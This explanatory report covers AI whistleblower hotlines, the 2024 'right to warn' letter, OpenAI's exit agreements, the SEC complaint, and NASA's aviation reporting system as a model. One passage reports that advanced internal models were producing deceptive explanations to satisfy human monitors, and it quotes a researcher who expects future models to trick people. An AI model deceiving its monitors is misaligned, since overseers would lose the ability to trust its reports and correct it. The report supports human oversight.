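# AI safety hotlines and the "right to warn": how employees and outsiders can report AI risks

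## Why would a regulator need warnings from inside an AI company?

An AI safety hotline is a dedicated channel for reporting concerns about AI risks. Most potential users work for frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of such companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The phrase "right to warn" now refers to the broader claim that AI company staff should be free to raise concerns about risks with boards, regulators, independent experts and, failing those, the public.

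The argument for hotlines and the right to warn starts from the fact that AI developers know a great deal about their models that governments do not, and mostly decide for themselves what to share. The signatories of the 2024 letter complained that companies had only weak obligations to share such information with governments and none to share it with anyone else. The European Union, California and New York have since enacted reporting duties, which require developers to share some of this information but not all of it.

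### What staff can see

Regulators can learn about a publicly sold model from customer complaints, academic tests and press coverage. They have no such sources for a model that a company uses only for its own work, and Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, conclude that regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal models exist, what they can do or what staff use them for. Companies often run these models with fewer safeguards than the public versions have, and some are "helpful-only" variants that comply with any request. Companies may also let internal models do things that no customer's chatbot is allowed to do, such as change the company's code or start training another model.

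In 2026, the public learned of one Anthropic model from the company's own risk report and of another from a data leak. The report, in August, described an internal "Model 2" that staff were using heavily for coding and data generation and that the company had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The leak, in March, included a draft blog post and revealed that Anthropic had finished training a model called Claude Mythos, as Fortune (2026) reported.

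Staff also see test results that the company may never publish. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a paper with several contributors from Google DeepMind, lists what a government would want: safety evaluations, evidence that a model can deceive people or help with weapons, near misses, and internal safety procedures that failed or that nobody followed. Some of this reaches the press. On 24 November 2026, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who saw a dangerously widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. The most advanced internal systems were reportedly producing deceptive explanations meant to satisfy human monitors, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. But the sources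 are unnamed and readers cannot inspect the tests, so a regulator who relies on press reports can do little more than other readers to check the claims.

Security is similarly opaque. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, points to several ways of protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and could be stolen, but outsiders could not tell whether leading developers used them. It also cites a 2024 index on which major developers scored an average of 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about what they did to reduce them. Those scores are two years old and based on reports the developers submitted themselves.

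A decision to overrule a safety objection is the hardest thing to see from outside, as it may leave no record beyond a few internal messages. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly in September 2026, one colleague wrote in a staff chat that he had said "what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Even a company's own leaders can miss such things. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) observe in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that the people who carry out safety procedures know more about them than senior management and the board do.

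### What reports, audits and inspections miss

Regulators get most of their information from developers' own reports. The statutes that California and New York enacted in 2025 require large developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Kwon and Casper object that the summaries give the regulator the company's conclusions without the underlying test data, and that neither statute provides a way to verify them. The summaries can also be out of date. A company could assess a system in January, then retrain it and connect it to new tools every day through February, without owing anyone a new disclosure until the next quarterly summary, as long as it classed each change as minor. In the EU, companies must submit detailed model reports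 when they place a model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, officials mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. Incident reports do cover internal models, but they come after something has gone wrong.

Homewood and colleagues discuss audits in which an outsider checks whether a developer keeps to its own safety framework, the policy that sets out how it will manage severe risks. They cite evidence that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have not shared with upper management. But these reviews are voluntary, the company can choose what to show the reviewer, and staff may censor themselves. In the least demanding version, the reviewer looks only at material such as public documents and organisation charts, so a company whose engineers skip tests could easily pass. A company can also comply fully with a framework that is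 too weak.

Inspectors at American nuclear plants work on site, with real-time access to monitoring data. Kwon and Casper found nothing comparable in the AI rules they examined. Some of these rules let officials demand documents, and one federal bill would let them demand code, training data and model weights. But officials must know that a model exists before they can ask for it. Kwon and Casper point out that under that bill, a company could run a highly capable internal system for years, in breach of its duties, without being detected unless it released the system or a whistleblower came forward.

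The best reason for a regulator to want warnings from inside is that an employee can tell an official which document to ask for. These warnings can't replace inspections, though. An employee has to recognise the problem, understand that it matters to a regulator and accept a risk to her career, and a regulator who hears only from worried people never learns what normal operations look like. Even so, *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) took a random sample from lists of well-known whistleblowers in many industries and found that at least 90% of those sampled had worked for the organisation they exposed.

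### Three kinds of channel

Suppose an engineer discovers that her company has started using a new model to work on its own code before finishing the tests its safety policy requires. The help she needs from a hotline depends on what she wants to happen next.

An employee who notices a safety lapse may not know whether it is serious, or whom she may lawfully tell. She needs an advice line, a confidential service that helps people judge a concern and decide what to do about it. A lawyer on the line might suggest that she ask her manager one more question, warn her not to copy any files, or explain how to reach a regulator. The adviser has to promise to act for her alone and to pass nothing on without her consent. Beri and Baker recommend that a government whistleblower office for AI also advise people who are in distress or unsure whether they have grounds for a report. The idea is sensible,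 but an office that investigates companies would find it harder to promise not to act on what it hears.

The engineer may think the lapse was an honest mistake that other companies are likely to repeat. A safety reporting system collects reports to find and share safety lessons, not to punish. The American model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. Bommasani and colleagues describe it as gathering confidential reports of aviation safety incidents. An AI equivalent could remove the engineer's name from her account and alert every developer to the same weakness. People who report to such a system may be describing their own errors, so they need both secrecy and a promise that the report will not lead to their punishment.

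If the engineer believes that the company broke the law and wants someone to stop it, she needs a tip line, a channel through which an authority collects information for investigation and enforcement. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, runs one as part of a whistleblower programme that recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, according to Beri and Baker. Promising that nobody will be punished would defeat the purpose of a tip line. The engineer needs to know that officials will read her tip and keep her name confidential, and that the law will protect her job.

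Mistaking one kind of reporting channel for another is dangerous. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were complicit in the wrongdoing they reported. Such a person might safely confess to a well-run safety reporting system but could incriminate herself by telling a tip line the same thing.

### Names and lawyers

The recipient of an anonymous report does not know who sent it, while the recipient of a confidential report knows but promises not to reveal the name. Anonymity gives stronger protection against a careless recipient or a court order, because the recipient has no name to disclose. But it makes follow-up questions difficult, unless the channel includes some form of anonymous mailbox, and it makes it harder to judge whether the sender was in a position to know. The content of an anonymous report can also help identify the sender. If five people saw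 a test result, for example, a report that describes the result points to those five.

Beri and Baker suggest that AI staff should be able to send anonymous tips through an online platform or through a lawyer, who can vouch for the client and relay questions. Only 13% of the whistleblowers they studied reported anonymously, but they put little weight on that figure because they sampled famous cases, and an anonymous source's case is less likely to become famous. Six of the thirteen signatories to the 2024 letter withheld their names.

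Conversations with a lawyer are also protected by legal privilege, which means a court generally cannot force the lawyer or client to disclose what they told each other in confidence for legal advice. A promise of confidentiality alone is weaker, and an adviser who isn't supervised by a lawyer may have to answer a subpoena. Privilege has limits that a frightened employee could easily overlook. It covers the conversation but not the underlying facts, so she cannot make a test log secret by sending it to her lawyer. It also belongs to the client, and a company's in-house lawyer represents the company, so an employee who confides in that lawyer has in effect told her employer.

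### Contracts, shares and retaliation

Many employees sign agreements that limit what they can say about their company before they have any concerns to report. A non-disclosure agreement forbids them to share the company's confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if it uses only public information, so a former employee could breach it by repeating criticism published in a newspaper. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign such agreements, according to insiders whose complaints appear in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024). Courts may refuse to enforce some of these terms against a person who goes to a regulator, but the terms can still deter people who cannot afford a court case.

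Companies have secrets that deserve protection. A trade secret is information, such as a training method, that has commercial value because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. But an engineer may be unable to explain why a model worries her without revealing how it works. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that a designated government hotline or office would serve companies as well as whistleblowers, because officials with set procedures could handle sensitive disclosures securely.

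An employee who speaks out also risks losing money. AI companies pay staff partly in equity (shares or rights to shares), which usually vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages over several years. Unvested equity normally lapses when she leaves, so a dismissal can cost her far more than her salary. Vested equity is pay she has already earned, but if the shares do not trade on an exchange, she may need the company's cooperation to sell them, and the company can withhold it. The 2024 letter therefore asked companies not to punish criticism by hindering "any vested economic benefit".

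Retaliation is any harm done to someone because they reported, including dismissal, demotion and interference with vested shares. Beri and Baker studied 30 prominent whistleblowing cases from 1978 to 2020. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and between 43% and 57% saw their career prospects damaged. (The ranges reflect cases in which the record was unclear.) The true rate of retaliation across all reports may well be lower, because a whistleblower whose employer quietly fixed the problem would probably not have been included. Expected retaliation matters as much as the actual rate when people decide whether to report, and fear of retaliation weighed against speaking up in over 40% of the cases.

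### Harms that break no law

The usual remedy for retaliation is to make a report a protected disclosure, which means the law forbids the employer from punishing the person who made it. Many such laws protect reports of illegal conduct. This works tolerably well for fraud but badly for AI because, as Bommasani and colleagues note, a developer that releases a model without following its own safety policy may not violate any existing law.

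Bullock and Arnold object to protecting staff for reporting breaches of company policy, because companies would then have a reason to adopt weaker policies to reduce the number of protected reports. They prefer a test based on the danger itself, and cite the American statute for federal employees, which protects an employee who reasonably believes that a disclosure shows a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

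I is not obvious that the most serious AI warnings would meet even that test.

One researcher told Axios that if companies keep making models much smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", a remark that IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* repeated. The danger is substantial if the researcher is right, but a tip-line investigator would have little to investigate, because the remark concerns models that nobody has trained yet and alleges no offence or incident. Colleagues with access to the same systems also disagree. Some of the insiders in Daily Sabah's summary think the problem can be fixed, while others want training halted. To choose between these opinions, an official would need evidence that is mostly inside the companies.

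## What did the 2024 "right to warn" letter ask for, and what came of it?

The 2024 letter followed a dispute over the contracts OpenAI gave departing employees. The company had asked them to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI withdrew the threat after journalists exposed it. But confidentiality agreements still stopped staff from discussing risks the public did not know about, and the letter's signatories asked AI companies to loosen these agreements too.

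### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that she had seen OpenAI's exit agreement. It barred former employees from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Piper wrote that anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, likely worth millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2024).

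Technology workers often accept lower salaries in return for equity, which can make up most of their pay, according to Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024). OpenAI was in effect asking departing staff to stay silent to keep equity they had already earned. The ban on criticism came with a release of claims, in which a person gives up the right to sue. A company letter quoted by Hasnain gave departing staff 60 days to sign the release if they wanted to keep their equity.

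Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecast AI progress, refused. He resigned in April 2024 because he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", as he told his team in an email that NZ Herald quoted. He valued his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, while TIME put it at about $2 million. Because he refused, he could criticise the company, but he still couldn't reveal its secrets under the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining.

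OpenAI backed down within a week of Piper's report. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that on 23 May the company told former staff it would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo kept his equity. OpenAI also promised to remove the ban on criticism from its exit paperwork, and to release former employees from the ban unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

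OpenAI's release of former employees from their agreements not to criticise the company was less clear than its announcement. Some received a message that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than cancelling it. OpenAI told Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, that he could criticise the company again, but did not say whether he could mention the agreement itself. He wrote back to ask permission before saying anything in public.

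It is unclear whether Altman knew about the equity terms. Gizmodo reported on leaked documents showing that he and other executives had signed papers containing them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before he wrote. In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov told a federal court that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025). Altman may have signed without reading, and Markov now works for Anthropic, a competitor. But by Kwon's account, the threat was in the paperwork for about five years, and OpenAI released former staff from it only after the press reports.

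### The letter of 4 June

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared twelve days after OpenAI's retreat. Of its thirteen signatories, eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. (The New York Times report carried by NZ Herald counted only nine OpenAI insiders.) Six people signed anonymously, four of them current OpenAI employees and two former. The only current employee of any company to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who said he had nothing in particular to warn about.

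Three well-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. The thirteen signatories were few compared with the staff at these companies, so the letter is poor evidence of what most employees thought. It more strongly suggests that some OpenAI employees were afraid to be seen criticising the company, even after it had promised not to take away their equity.

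The signatories argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could not be relied on to change this. They had some reason to doubt such structures. OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his candour, but he returned within days and the company replaced most of the board.

OpenAI responded that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and that staff already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline.

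### What each principle would require

The letter ends with four principles for companies to adopt. The most detailed guide to them is *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, by William Saunders, a signatory who had left OpenAI in February 2024. Saunders matched each principle to a type of information. He counted any non-public information about a company as confidential. Within that category, he counted as trade secrets and other intellectual property only information about how the company's systems work that a competitor could use to copy them.

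The first principle deals with public information and personal opinions. A company could not make or enforce any agreement that bans criticism about risks, or obstruct critics who want to sell their vested shares. CNBC reported that in at least two sales OpenAI arranged, current employees could sell up to $10 million of equity and former employees only $2 million. Saunders complained that OpenAI had not ruled out excluding its critics from these sales.

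Following the second principle is harder than deleting a clause. A company would have to help set up a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The word "verifiably" suggests that an employee should be able to check for herself that nobody can identify her. Saunders wanted reports to reach the outside recipients at the same time as the board, so that directors could not suppress them. His example of a bad system is a phone line to a single board member who can tell who is calling.

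A regulator that used these reports to investigate a company would be running a tip line. The independent organisation would be closer to a safety reporting system. Saunders hoped the organisation would have enough standing to announce that several people had raised confidential concerns and that the company was behaving irresponsibly on a particular issue, without giving details. None of the recipients would act for the employee, and the signatories did not ask for an advice line.

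Under the third principle, a company would support "a culture of open criticism" and let staff raise concerns with the public as well, provided trade secrets stayed protected. Suppose managers say in a meeting that they do not care whether their model makes fair decisions. The remark is confidential, but it would not help anyone copy the model, so Saunders thought an employee should be able to repeat it outside the company. He also imagined a company that encourages staff to post every month about how their safety work is going, "warts and all", and then quietly reprimands anyone whose post is negative. That company would break the principle even if its written policy was perfect. An employee who used the monthly post to attack her manager over something unrelated to AI systems would be abusing it.

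### When staff could go public with secrets

Under the fourth principle, a company would promise not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information related to a concern "after other processes have failed". This is the most radical of the principles because it covers every kind of confidential information related to the concern, including trade secrets.

Under this promise, staff can go public straight away if the company has no adequate process for reporting anonymously to its board, regulators and an independent organisation. Once the company has such a process, they must try it first and go public only as a last resort. This gives a company that doesn't want employees talking to journalists a reason to build the channel described in the second principle, and to build it well.

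The letter does not define "adequate" beyond requiring anonymity and listing the recipients. Saunders wrote that if the other processes are "fair and responsive", nobody should ever need the public option. In his example, an employee called Eve reports a concern through an anonymous process that gives the company 30 days to explain how it will address the problem. When she hears nothing in that time, she talks to a reporter, revealing as little confidential information as she can. If she had skipped the process and posted the company's intellectual property in an angry thread, she would have lost her claim to protection.

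If the company never replies to Eve, the process has clearly failed. But the company might reply on day 29 that it has considered her concern and disagrees with it. It is then unclear whether the process has failed or who gets to decide. Saunders said only that companies should not punish people for criticising the process or for claiming publicly that it has failed.

The third and fourth principles may also conflict. Under the third, an employee seems free to repeat the managers' remark about fairness at once, since it reveals no trade secret. But the fourth contains a general concession that "concerns should be raised through such a process initially", which a company could cite to insist that she report internally first. Saunders conceded that the principles were not fully precise and that anyone implementing them would have to work out further details.

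### Objections to the letter

Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that AI staff needed some whistleblower protection but thought the letter was a serious mistake. He objected that it would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose confidential information on their own judgement, and that such disclosures could be dangerous.

This complaint about trade secrets doesn't apply to most of the letter. The first principle does not cover confidential information, the second allows sharing it only with a few chosen recipients, and the third protects trade secrets. The fourth has no such exception. It relies on the signatories' statement that people should avoid releasing confidential information "unnecessarily", which leaves a lot to the judgement of someone who is frightened and in a hurry. Some AI secrets are also dangerous in themselves. If an employee published a model's answers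 to prove that it can help build a weapon, they would also be publishing instructions for building one.

Achiam's point about judgement is harder to dismiss. When the letter appeared, the signatories evidently did not believe that companies had adequate processes, so by the letter's terms staff could go public immediately, and the employee alone would decide whether the danger justified it. The letter does not require her belief to be reasonable or the danger to be serious, whereas the American statute for federal employees requires both. "Carte blanche" would be an exaggeration in a company with a working channel, because other people would get a chance to examine the concern before she could publish it.

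Achiam also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they thought a colleague might later expose them. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had asked her about ethical concerns before launches, knowing that she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. But she was describing objections made inside the company, not the outside disclosures that worried Achiam.

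The phrase "risk-related" is another difficulty. The risks listed in the letter range from entrenched inequality and misinformation to human extinction. Saunders defined a risk-related concern as an argument that a system "is causing now or could cause harm in the future", which would cover nearly any product complaint. His definition does exclude office grievances and the disclosure of secrets unrelated to a concern.

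This breadth does little harm in the first principle, since a company loses little if former employees may criticise it using public information. It matters much more in the fourth, where the same phrase determines whether someone may publish a trade secret. The signatories could have kept the broad definition for criticism and required a reasonable belief in a serious danger before anyone published secrets. That would have answered much of Achiam's objection, though employees would still have had to judge for themselves whether a danger was serious enough.

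### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's contracts. Stephen Kohn's law firm followed up on 1 July with a letter urging the SEC's chairman to investigate, according to *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (Kohn, 2024). The letter became public on 13 July.

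The complaint was narrower than the open letter. It relied on an existing SEC rule that forbids companies from impeding people who want to tell the agency about possible securities violations, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) noted. The whistleblowers therefore had to show only that OpenAI's contracts could keep people from reporting to the SEC, not that its technology was dangerous.

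They alleged four violations, listed in KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from Kohn's firm. OpenAI's bans on criticism made no exception for reports to the SEC. Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Employees also had to keep the agreements secret, even though the agreements broke securities law. Finally, they had to give up the financial awards Congress created for successful whistleblowers.

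Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper contract and make it tell past and current staff about their right to report. He argued that OpenAI's promise to reform should not spare it, saying the agency had previously penalised a company that had agreed to correct its contracts. The Washington Post reported in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation.

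Even complete success would have met only part of the letter's demands. Suppose OpenAI had skipped a safety test. If the company had told investors that the test was complete, an engineer could have reported it to the SEC, because misleading investors can be a securities violation. If the company had told them nothing, she might have had no securities violation to report.

On 1 August, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, wrote to Altman, citing both the complaint and the open letter. He asked whether OpenAI had changed its agreements, and how many employees had asked since 2023 for permission to give information to federal authorities. The second answer would have shown whether staff were using the consent procedure or staying silent. Grassley described the open letter as a demand that companies exempt employees from their non-disclosure agreements. That overstates the demand,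 since the signatories accepted that most trade secrets should stay secret.

### What companies had adopted by late 2026

Companies have made the most progress on the first principle, although OpenAI changed its policy before the letter came out, mostly because of Kokotajlo's refusal and the press coverage. The change seems to have had practical effects. 24 Chasa's *Служител на OpenAI напусна и призова за защити като в АЕЦ* reports that David Robinson, who had led transparency work in OpenAI's safety team, left in autumn 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic arguing that the company's culture was not working. Under the old exit agreement, such an essay could have cost him all his vested equity.

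There has been less progress on the second principle. OpenAI had its integrity hotline in 2024, and Anthropic had an anonymous line for staff to report breaches of its safety policy. Both met part of the demand for anonymity. But the signatories wanted a process that also reached regulators and an independent organisation, which an internal hotline alone does not do.

OpenAI's conduct in October 2026 suggests that it had not accepted the third principle either. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reported that the company dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The letter asked companies to let staff take risk-related concerns to such an organisation, as long as trade secrets stayed protected. OpenAI did not disclose what the researchers had shared, so outsiders cannot tell whether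 it was a worrying test result or a valuable training method. But the company said they had acted "outside established company procedures", which implies that staff needed its approval to share the information, whatever it was.

Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, cited the dismissals as evidence of the dangers of self-regulation. Koch helps AI whistleblowers for a living, so he is hardly neutral, but he is right that the company had an obvious interest in the case it was judging.

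The fourth principle looks furthest from adoption, at least at OpenAI. The company has dismissed people for giving confidential information to a safety organisation, so it is unlikely to tolerate employees giving it to a newspaper.

Even a company that adopted all four principles could break them without outsiders being able to prove it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with her dismissal. She denies the accusation. The paper calls on Congress to protect AI whistleblowers by law, as California has begun to do. However, *California AI Law Created Illusion of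 Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to California's law narrowed the group of employees who qualify.

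## How does confidential safety reporting work in aviation?

The signatories of the 2024 letter wanted AI staff to be able to take concerns to an independent organisation as well as to boards and regulators. American aviation workers have had one since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and anyone else who notices a hazard can report it in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs ASRS, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation and licenses pilots, provides most of the money. A pilot who reports an honest mistake can often avoid a penalty.

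### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, heavy snow stopped landings at Washington National Airport, and a Trans World Airlines (TWA) flight diverted to Dulles Airport. A controller cleared the crew for their approach when the plane was still 44 miles from the airport. The pilots took this as permission to descend immediately to 1,800 feet, although their chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for that part of the route. The captain noticed the higher figure on the way down, but according to the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, the crew decided it did not apply because the controller had already cleared them. The plane hit Mount Weather in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

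The pilots expected the controller to tell them about any altitude limit, while the controller assumed the pilots were responsible for avoiding high ground. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, concluded in *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia, December 1, 1974* (1975) that the probable cause of the accident was the crew's decision to descend too early.

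Six weeks before the crash, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place at night and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper that makes the case for confidential reporting, the United pilots discovered their error after landing and told their company's new internal reporting programme, and United warned all its pilots. TWA's pilots never saw the warning, because airlines had no way of sharing such reports.

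This is the usual explanation of why aviation needed ASRS, but it leaves out that the NTSB also blamed the FAA for failing to clear up confusion over air traffic terminology that the agency had known about for several years. A shared reporting system might well have got United's warning to the TWA crew, but it would not have made the FAA act sooner on a problem it already knew about.

The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in spring 1975. On an early form, it promised to take no disciplinary action over incidents reported within five days. But the agency soon recognised that pilots would be reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so it asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA had no power to punish anyone, and it wanted the reports for its research into human error. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting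 System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

NASA is independent of the FAA's enforcement staff but relies on FAA funding to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, according to NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing that asked for permission to keep collecting them. An advisory committee from across the aviation industry reviews proposed changes to the system. NASA credits the committee's early members with persuading their unions and associations to accept ASRS.

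### What happens to a report

In *Why Should I Participate?*, a presentation for private pilots, Koteskey describes a report about Los Angeles International Airport. A pilot had noticed that a concrete area beside a runway looked like a taxiway but led nowhere. A crew that turned onto it by mistake could have run off the runway.

People send these reports by filling in a form, nearly always online. The sender's name and contact details go on an identity strip at the top, facts such as the weather and type of aircraft go in the middle, and an account of what happened goes at the bottom. The form also has a warning in capital letters against using it to report accidents or crimes.

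Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA bars them from holding a continuing job with the FAA or an airline. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the sender's name still attached. Someone who ignores the warning on the form could therefore give the authorities evidence against herself.

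With other reports, the analysts decide which hazards are urgent and group accounts of the same event. They may phone the sender if anything is unclear. NASA then mails the identity strip back to the sender and keeps no copy. The analysts delete names, airlines and any other details that could identify the people involved, and NASA eventually destroys the original report.

A report to ASRS is therefore confidential while the analysts may still have questions for the sender, and anonymous after that. The FAA stated in 2021 that NASA had never breached the system's confidentiality.

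In the Los Angeles case, ASRS sent a notice to the airport's manager in January 2023. The airport replied that the concrete was part of a tunnel system and could not be removed. It was already painted green with a yellow X and it met the official standards. But the airport agreed that the markings might be hard to see in bad weather and promised to repaint the X larger and closer to the edge of the runway.

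Analysts also choose reports for a searchable public database and a monthly newsletter called *CALLBACK*. NASA records the general category of every report but fully analyses only some. It does not check whether the published accounts are true.

ASRS has no authority to fix anything. In its first three months, it sent 130 alerts and received replies to 108, and recipients were acting on 70, according to Billings, a doctor who helped found the system at NASA. Hazards can persist when nobody acts. In a report included in NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), an air traffic controller described a small plane crossing the path of a jet at the same altitude as the jet approached Teterboro, New Jersey. The controller was "begging, absolutely begging" for someone to review the route, and wrote that controllers had been "screaming about this for years".

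### What the immunity covers

People who report to ASRS receive two kinds of protection. First, a federal regulation forbids the FAA from using the report, or anything it learns from the report, to punish them, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. Second, if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, such as from radar, a waiver can spare them the penalty.

One private pilot told ASRS that he had flown into restricted airspace around Monterey, California, for about a minute, after trying at least four times to reach the controllers by radio. His aircraft was broadcasting its position, so the FAA could have detected the intrusion without his help. If it had, under the terms in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency would not fine him or suspend his licence if he met four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved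 a crime, an accident or evidence that he lacked the qualifications or competence to fly. The FAA must not have found him in violation of its rules in the previous five years. Finally, he must use the date-stamped identity strip that NASA posts back to him to prove that he sent his report within 10 days of the violation, or of the day he became aware of it or should have done.

Even if the waiver spares a pilot the penalty, the FAA can still formally find that he broke the rules, and the finding stays on his record. It also disqualifies him from a second waiver if he breaks the rules again within five years. Sending in reports does not use up the waiver, so a pilot who reports often but never comes to the FAA's attention remains eligible for it.

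The waiver's 10-day deadline encourages pilots to report mistakes promptly. An FAA investigation may not reach a pilot until after the deadline, so a pilot who waits to see whether anyone noticed a mistake could lose the protection. Prompt reporting also means NASA gets the pilot's account while he still remembers the details.

The waiver is legally weaker than the ban on using reports as evidence because it appears in an advisory circular, a type of FAA guidance that does not have the force of law. It also binds only the FAA, and the circular does not protect pilots from being dismissed by their airline for what they report. NASA's 2025 filing mentions protection against "employment action", but the filing also covers a sister system for railways, which operates under agreements with the rail companies, so the phrase may refer only to that system.

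### What the numbers can show

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 11,992 in June 2026. It received 106,087 in all of 2023, and in September 2025 NASA estimated that it might receive up to 126,000 a year. The total had passed 2.3 million by April 2026, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), and NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts.

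The number of reports depends on both how many incidents happen and how many of the people involved choose to report them, so these figures do not measure how dangerous flying is. If 100 pilots misread a chart and 20% report it, ASRS receives 20 reports. If a clearer chart halves the mistakes to 50 but 60% of those pilots report theirs, ASRS receives 30. Several people may also report the same incident, and a pilot who fears a penalty has more reason to report than one who just saw something odd.

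People can easily interpret either a rise or a fall in the number of reports as good news. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, and then climbed again. NASA called the 2023 surge a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be right, but more flights or more mistakes would also have produced more reports.

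Monthly reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), an industry body that runs a reporting programme for smaller operators, fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that seasonal effects, better safety and better training may explain the fall, but acknowledges that people might be reporting less. The FAA's count of drones entering controlled airspace rose from a few hundred a year to several thousand between 2014 and 2025. The foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* attributes this rise both to more encounters and to more willingness to report them.

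NASA acknowledges that voluntary reports are not a representative sample, although people sometimes treat them as one. Billings thought their value lay in careful study of the stories people told, not in counting them. One good description of confusing runway markings is enough to justify repainting them. To find out how many pilots had misread the markings, the airport would need a more complete record, such as radar tracks of every plane that used the runway.

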